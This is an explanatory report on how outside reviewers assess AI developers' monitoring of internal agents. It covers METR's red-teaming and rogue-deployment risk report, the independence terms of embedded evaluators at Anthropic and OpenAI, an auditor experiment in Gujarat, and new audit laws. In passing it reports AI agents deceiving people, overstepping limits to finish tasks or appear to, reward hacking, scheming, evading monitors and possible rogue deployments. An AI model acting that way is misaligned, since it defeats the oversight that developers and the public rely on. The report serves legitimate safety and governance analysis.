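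Two red-teamers who work separately could estimate how many weaknesses neither has found. Suppose one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second tester found four of the first tester's ten, or 40%. If the second tester also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20, in total. Together the testers have found 14, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. For monitoring systems, the estimate is probably too low, because both testers will tend to find the easy weaknesses, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance.

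The OpenAI findings also cover only the system as it stood on and before 21 July. Rein and Kaufman left out changes that OpenAI was making during the visit. They therefore did not test the staged system that OpenAI described on 18 August, with its half-hour targets for alerts. By the time METR published the summary, 72 days after the visit ended, OpenAI had already changed the system.

### Four developers at once

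METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, had a broader scope than the red-team exercises. It assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March, and monitoring was one part of that assessment. METR's access included the models' raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what confidential information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

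METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess agents' means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

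To assess agents' motives, METR relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

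METR's evidence on whether agents had the opportunity to start a rogue deployment included the red-teaming at Anthropic and what the companies said about their monitoring. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Agents might start a small rogue deployment, but METR judged that they could not hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

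That conclusion is reassuring only to the extent that the company is ready to investigate. Anthropic had the evidence of its agents' unintended internet access for about three months before it began looking. METR's finding applies only once a company is looking hard, and does not cover how long a small deployment might run before anyone starts looking.

The public report is also of limited use for comparing the four companies, and a customer can't tell from it which has the best monitoring. METR tried not to invite such comparisons, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Under the terms of participation, the companies could also withdraw without any public notice.

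Assessing whole companies has a clear advantage over testing one model at its release, because agents can do harm inside a developer before they are released to the public. METR designed the process to be repeated and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so it did not intend the first round's conclusion to hold for long.

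### What outsiders can learn from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues, a group from the University of Oxford and SaferAI with two independent researchers, had no inside access, so they used public documents to describe a generic developer that uses AI agents to write code. They then applied three methods of safety analysis from older industries to look for accidents that can happen even when no single part has failed.

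The first method checks whether an organisation's plans assign every necessary job to someone. The group found that developers had published a fair amount about monitors and access controls, but much less about who updates the rules behind them. Public documents named someone who could temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. The developers may well have such a person. An outside reviewer could find out by asking for the person's name and a record of the last time they used the power.

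In the second method, reviewers look for ways a control could fail by acting too late or in the wrong circumstances. This is how they found the two kinds of delay described earlier. In the third, they examine how safeguards weaken in ordinary use. Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision may be sensible, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.

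In the four-term product from the first section, about 62% of harmful runs ended in action. If each of the four shares fell by five percentage points, that figure would drop to about 49%. More than half of harmful runs would then not lead to action, even though no single team would see a change large enough to worry about.

When a developer switches to a new model, the agents' behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Reviewers therefore have good reason to repeat the staged cases after every major model change, even if the monitoring system itself hasn't changed.

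The group also doubts that human code review is as independent as it looks. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a person who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it rather than whether the code should exist. A reviewer could test this by giving some staff the code alone and others the code with the explanation, then comparing how many planted faults each set of staff finds.

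These findings are hypotheses about real developers. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed any of them with operational data, and that other analysts might have drawn the system differently. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. Their third method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent deliberately trying to evade its monitors. They also treat monitoring as something that happens after a session ends, but OpenAI has since described a monitor that can pause a run in progress.

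The desk analysis is most useful as a list of what to measure over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors track coverage, the delay between an alert and an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per human reviewer, the quality of a sample of those reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. A three-week visit can record each of these once, but detecting drift takes repeated measurements. Because the details could help an attacker, they would publish only aggregate or redacted figures and give the full data to a designated auditor under a duty of confidentiality.

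## What makes a reviewer independent of the company?

Carlucci and colleagues would give the full figures to a designated auditor, but at present the developer nearly always designates the auditor. The terms on which a reviewer works are easier to check than the reviewer's motives, which nobody can inspect. Those terms are who appoints the reviewer, who pays, who grants access and can withdraw it, who chooses the staff the reviewer interviews, and who controls publication.

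Three arrangements from 2026 differ on these questions. In METR's pilot, four developers gave METR access for a single assessment of their internal agents. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

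| Question | METR's pilot, February to March | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's four assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | METR ran the exercise, and each company chose whether to join | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and equipment |
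| Who controls access? | Each company, which could leave without public notice | Anthropic, which excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI, on separate terms for each assessor |
| Who chooses the staff to interview? | METR's summary of the terms gives no rule | Employees may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | OpenAI selects the staff for Apollo, which may suggest names |
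| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redaction | METR, subject to redaction in narrow categories | The assessors, subject to redaction and some outright restrictions |

### Appointment and money

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators need to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. But in all three arrangements, the company decides whether to let the reviewer in. CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to independence.

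A company can gain from choosing its reviewer without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose five honest reviewers differ in skill and method, so their chances of finding a certain serious gap are 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. A reviewer picked at random would find it half the time. A company that hires whoever has written the mildest reports in the past may well end up with the reviewer who finds it 20% of the time. If that reviewer misses the gap, they will honestly report that they found no serious problem.

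OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those are sensible grounds for vetting people who will handle unreleased models. OpenAI could show that it screens for nothing else by publishing how many people it turns down and the reason for each refusal.

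Payment looks like the easier problem, because two of the reviewers have refused it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its evaluations, although developers have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, so they have some value to it beyond the review.

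A reviewer that refuses a company's fee still depends on the company for access. METR could replace a lost fee with a donation, but only OpenAI can let it examine OpenAI's unreleased models. A reviewer that expects to return therefore has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company, however the reviewer is funded. METR says its reliance on good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of its pilot and smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

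The four assessors also have different relationships with OpenAI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. Its new assignment covers whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge of the training, but may also make it reluctant to conclude that methods it helped test have failed.

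Goodfire is the hardest of the four to describe as an independent reviewer. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, thinks this looks much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also relays a report from The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain separate, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a financial interest in OpenAI's good opinion. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is closer to first-party review.

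### What a reviewer may see

Under Anthropic's terms, employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, but model architecture is excluded. This exclusion could matter more than it seems. METR's reassuring view of monitoring in the spring depended on the models being unable to do much reasoning without writing it down, which is a result of their architecture. If Anthropic changed that part of the design, METR might have to rely on the company to tell it. A signed statement from Anthropic for each model, saying whether it can do much reasoning without writing it down, would solve most of this problem.

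OpenAI has written separate terms for each assessor. In general, assessors can access some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can examine relevant code and training results, including the models' reasoning, and send questions to checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.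 This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because an embarrassing document will often contain intellectual property too.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the test was supposed to measure). It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

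METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on another assessment of the monitors. OpenAI concedes in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the alignment work is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

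A narrow scope helps reviewers answer a specific question, but it makes them less likely to find problems nobody has thought of. Anthropic's contractor platforms stayed unmonitored for eleven months because staff had not considered them a risk, and a review agreement written by the same staff would probably have left them out. A reviewer who is free to look beyond the agreed scope might notice such a gap. Letting reviewers spend even one day in ten on any system they choose would help.

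A developer can also withdraw access. The pilot allowed any company to leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose ten companies join such a review, three of them have a serious gap in their monitoring, and two of those three leave because they expect an unfavorable result. The public report then covers eight companies, one of which has a gap, so readers would put the rate at 12.5% when it was 30%. The reviewer could correct much of this by publishing the number of companies that left, without naming them. METR's report covered four companies, and under these terms a reader can't tell whether a fifth had started. Still, the option to leave silently may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part in something none of them had done before.

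### Who decides what the public reads

A developer that cannot veto a report can still redact much of what makes it convincing, so the terms for redaction deserve as much attention as the right to publish.

METR previously had to submit some of its reports to companies for approval, but the pilot's joint public report did not require it. METR sent companies a draft one week before publication as notice, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Companies could still redact or anonymise any of their own non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting detail was removed without any note.

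According to CNA's report on the July and August review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research could not disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, though they expected greater transparency in future. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can now say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This is an improvement because an unreasonable redaction now embarrasses the company.

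Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to every outside evaluator. It has three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval but see less than METR does. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Readers need to know an outside evaluator's tier to judge how independent its review is.

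A company's redactions can restrict a reviewer's report even when the two get on well. For its report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic, METR worked with internal data and staff interviews for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

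Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reasons for them. He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speedup might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He also said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. That can be true even though the public has to take more of those conclusions on trust. McCandlish added that this project was separate from the embedded team, so it is not a test of the October terms. It does suggest how a developer may use even a reasonable right to redact, especially while preparing to list its shares, as Anthropic was that month.

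OpenAI's agreements go beyond redaction and bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models matter a great deal to anyone worried about sabotage inside a developer. The public will therefore read only about released models, while the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and it may well be a fairer judge than the managers of the project under review, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

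Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could confirm this from the logs. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it may say when OpenAI has declined to attest and how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because people misremember things and one engineer may not know the whole story. But it relies on a company to certify evidence of its own failures, so how well it works will depend on whether Apollo can access the logs.

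A company can also control a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. An assessor should not publish a way past the monitors while it still works, but without a deadline, the company can delay the report by delaying the repair. Computer security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the company has not finished the repair.

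### The promise of employee-like access

In September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, many safety researchers said the terms fell well short of that promise.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives the most specific version of this criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before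 having a substantive conversation.

That last rule seems the most damaging of the restrictions. Reviewers should hear from employees who have noticed a problem and fear a manager's reaction, but those employees now know that the company will learn of the conversation beforehand. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so he knows this kind of work well, though he also has reason to be angry with OpenAI.

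Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors investigate or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

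The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise in its reply. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, since Anthropic had announced broader terms for METR a month earlier. OpenAI can more fairly say that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but insists that the programme does not fulfil the promise.

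In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, Apollo Research argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. It said that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo agreed to a pilot with less access and called it an ambitious first step. The concession is understandable, because refusing would have left Apollo with no access at all, but it shows how little bargaining power a reviewer has when the developer can invite someone else.

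Developers worry that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the concern is plausible. METR could reduce the risk by using separate teams that do not discuss their work with each other. However, this would also make it harder to spot a weakness at one company and look for it at the next, which is one advantage of having a single reviewer at several companies.

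Employee-like access would not by itself make a reviewer independent, since employees have the same access without being independent. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners, however, work for the regulator, and a bank cannot remove them. METR's team also works on site but lacks that legal authority. People who share an office for months tend to grow sympathetic to one another. A reviewer could guard against this by rotating staff and by having a colleague who has never worked at the company check the conclusions.

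### Publishing the terms

Most readers will never see a reviewer's contract, so they depend on the reviewer to describe it. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in the final report.

A common format, in which every reviewer answered the same questions about its terms, would let readers compare a review at OpenAI with one at Anthropic without having to interpret two differently worded announcements. It would also make awkward answers harder to leave out. But documenting the conditions of a review doesn't improve them. If the company chose the interviewees and removed the best evidence from the report, disclosing this would let readers know to trust the report less, but the report would be just as weak.

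Reviewers have been asking for such openness themselves. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot. This right may be the best condition that reviewers have won from OpenAI so far. An honest company loses very little by granting it, and a company that restricts a review has some reason to expect that the public will hear about it.

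### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on how much appointment and payment matter in practice comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India.

Gujarat required certain highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

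The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants. They assigned 233 at random to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured emissions again at a random sample of the audited plants, and the auditors knew that this might happen.
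- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants), and the worst polluters cut the most.

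This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change what auditors report. The researchers assigned plants at random, so differences between the plants are an unlikely explanation. The result also shows that better reports can change how audited companies behave, at least where a regulator reads them.

The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because the plants in the new system received all of them. Random assignment might have achieved little if auditors had not feared a second measurement. This matters for AI because some of the changes are harder to copy there than others.

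Repeat measurement is the hardest part to apply to AI monitoring. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's, but no instrument can measure how many harmful runs a monitoring system missed. A second team could repeat part of a review, such as a sample of the staged cases, or a developer could plant faults in a test copy of the system and count how many the reviewer found. Reviewers could even be paid for their accuracy on the planted faults. But planted faults may differ from real ones, so a reviewer who finds them may still miss real faults.

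Gujarat's auditors also did routine work and were interchangeable, whereas an AI reviewer needs rare skills and weeks to learn a system that few outsiders have seen. The auditors depended on fees from the plants, but METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI, so moving their pay to a central pool would change little. The pressure on them comes instead from wanting to be invited back. Random assignment is the part of the Gujarat reform most relevant to that pressure, because it ended the plants' power to choose a lenient auditor. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, while most of the reviewers described here can only publish their findings.

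The Gujarat experiment is better read as a warning about what could happen if outside review of AI becomes compulsory and commercial. Developers would then buy a certificate they need from firms competing to sell it, an arrangement very close to the one that failed in Gujarat. None of this suggests that AI reviewers falsify their findings in the way many of Gujarat's auditors did, and METR has published conclusions that its hosts would not have chosen.

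### Remedies

**Pooled funding** would separate a reviewer's income from the company under review. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and a board that they did not control would hire the reviewers. Pooled funding would matter most for commercial auditors, but it could also buy the tokens that METR now receives as gifts. The fund could not buy access to unreleased models unless the developer agreed to sell it, so contributors would also have to promise access.

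**Random assignment** would stop developers from choosing a lenient reviewer. In the example of five honest reviewers, it raises the chance of finding the gap from 20% to 50%. If 30% of monitoring systems have such a gap, as in the earlier calculation about false reassurance, the chance that a system has one despite a clean report falls from 26% to about 18%.

Few organisations are qualified, however, so a lottery may have just two or three candidates, and some of them will have conflicts of interest or lack the right expertise. A reviewer of biological safeguards cannot stand in for a specialist in interpretability. Until there are more reviewers, randomising what they examine may be more useful. A reviewer could draw lots to select the week of logs, the type of deployment and the employees to interview. This would prevent the developer from choosing what the reviewer sees, even though it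 still chose the reviewer.

**Cooling-off periods** could bar people from moving between a developer and its reviewer, in either direction, for a year or more. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year may soften a report today, and a former employee may end up judging a system that he or she helped to build. OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so the company accepts the principle. But in a small field, the people best able to review a monitoring system are often those who have built one, and a long ban might persuade them never to become reviewers. A developer could similarly agree not to buy an assessor until some time after the assessor's final report.

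**Public conflict registers** would cost the least. Each reviewer would list its donors, free tokens, joint research, former employers, shareholdings and any talks about being acquired, and would update the list during the review. A register would save readers from gathering this information themselves. METR's free tokens, Apollo's joint research with OpenAI and OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire are already public, but each in a different place. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, though, and readers may not know how far to discount a finding because of one.

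## What do laws and standards require?

Some of these remedies are becoming law in a limited form. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, and in September California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits. None of the three laws uses random assignment or pooled funding, so developers will still choose and pay their own auditors.

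| Instrument | Who faces review | Who reviews | Test of independence | Does it reach monitoring systems? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An outside auditor | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Probably, if the developer's safety framework relies on them | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Volunteers only | An organisation the state has designated | No operational or management dependence; pay cannot depend on the result | If compliance with state law depends on them | State rules due by 1 January 2028 |
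| California AB 1405 | Anyone who buys an audit of compliance with state law | A registered auditor | No conflicting interests, no auditing of one's own work | If compliance with state law depends on them | 1 January 2029 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An external auditor | No legal test | Possibly, as internal controls | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission; outside evaluators under the code | Freedom from the developer's control | As safeguards against serious risks | Duties since 2 August 2025 |
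| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Users of remote biometric identification | Two competent people | Each must verify separately | No | 2 December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Companies that seek a certificate for how they manage AI | A certification body | Impartiality | Only as part of the company's procedures | 2025, voluntary |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An outside auditor | No part in making or using the tool, no financial interest | No | Enforced since July 2023 |

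### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

California and New York already required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as a significant step further because it requires an independent third party to audit the developer's compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) draws the same contrast between self-reporting and outside verification.

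The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The revenue threshold is $500 million for the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies above it, as the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* notes.

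According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what those frameworks must address, including mitigations, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. Although the law doesn't treat monitoring as a separate subject, a developer that relies on monitors to control its internal agents should therefore expect the auditor to look at them.

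How thoroughly an auditor can test a developer's monitoring will depend partly on how specific the developer's framework is. Almost any working monitor would satisfy a promise that the company "monitors internal use", while a promise to read 99% of agent runs and catch 80% of staged attacks gives the auditor two figures to test. The vaguer promise is safer for the developer, and Stelling and colleagues' low scores for existing frameworks suggest that many promises are vague. Illinois officials could reduce this problem by issuing guidance on which figures a framework should contain.

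To be independent, the auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It presumably permits the audit fee, since auditors would otherwise have to work unpaid, and it may also permit an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year.

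Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has a long-established body of such rules, but there are very few for auditing AI monitoring systems, and METR was still working without an established template in 2026. The first auditors will therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as an adequate test.

The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, which is much shorter than the 72 days METR took to publish its summary on OpenAI. A summary published on time could still omit the coverage figures a reader would need.

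Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue. Bad publicity may be the larger deterrent, especially for a developer that sells to banks or governments.

The law passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Legislators amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others, according to the Daily Herald, a local newspaper. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit, added protection for proprietary information and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The first two changes probably make the audits better. The delay is harder to justify on safety grounds, given how quickly METR expected the risk to grow.

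### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

Under an early version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Later versions replaced this plan with a state commission that would write standards for assessing AI systems.

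Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the state standards from the bill. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the amendments but still called the bill premature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed an earlier version, in which an audit could assess a model against an "advanced safety standard" that went beyond the law's minimum. In the final text, a covered audit assesses only the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law".

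Monitoring can still fall within that definition because California already requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promises monitoring, then monitoring is arguably necessary for compliance. As in Illinois, the auditor has less to examine when the developer makes fewer commitments.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and reaches conclusions free from the assessed company's control. The organisation can accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

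That last rule blocks only the crudest kind of pressure. As in Gujarat, an auditor may still fear losing the client. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has the same worry about AI evaluators. They tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, she says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

SB 813 also states that nobody has to hire a verification organisation to develop or operate an AI system. After an accident, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Dropping the presumption of reasonable care was sensible, since a weak certificate would have protected a careless developer, but it also removed one of the main reasons to buy a certificate. California's designation may be most useful in Illinois, where developers must hire an auditor and will want one whose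 competence a public body has checked. But California's deadline for writing its rules is the day Illinois's audits begin, so there may be no designated organisations in time for the first round.

The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without joining a public registry. Registered auditors may not evaluate a system that they materially designed, built or operated for the client. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with material responsibility for its subject.

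The rule is weaker for auditors who go to work for the developer they audited. An earlier draft barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law prohibits seeking or accepting one only while the person is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. For example, a reviewer who could not see a developer's internal messages would have to say so if that left a material gap. The report goes to the client, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. The law may not cover voluntary work such as METR's red-teaming, because the purpose of that work is to find weaknesses rather than to assess compliance.

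Licensed accountants can comply more easily. The law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards and their report covers the required subjects. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but those standards don't cover how to stage a realistic attack on a monitor, so they would need technical partners.

California may go further. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies building the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring embedded evaluators would legally oblige OpenAI and Anthropic to provide access they now grant voluntarily.

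### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily promised outside auditing in an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The agreement also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

The accord covers companies in every state and applies before 2028. But it has no legal force, so a company can hire a lenient auditor, or show a good one very little, without breaking the law. Its value will depend on whether companies publish the terms on which their auditors work. A board committee could help by receiving the auditor's report directly, before the managers who run the monitoring can soften it.

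### What a thin audit mandate produced in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of AI software that scores or ranks job candidates, but leaves much of the detail to the companies. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law sets no limit on these differences, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

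For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The figures don't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. If 40% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean that about 12% of those employers complied. If only 5% used one, compliance would be around 90%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which is closer to the truth, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

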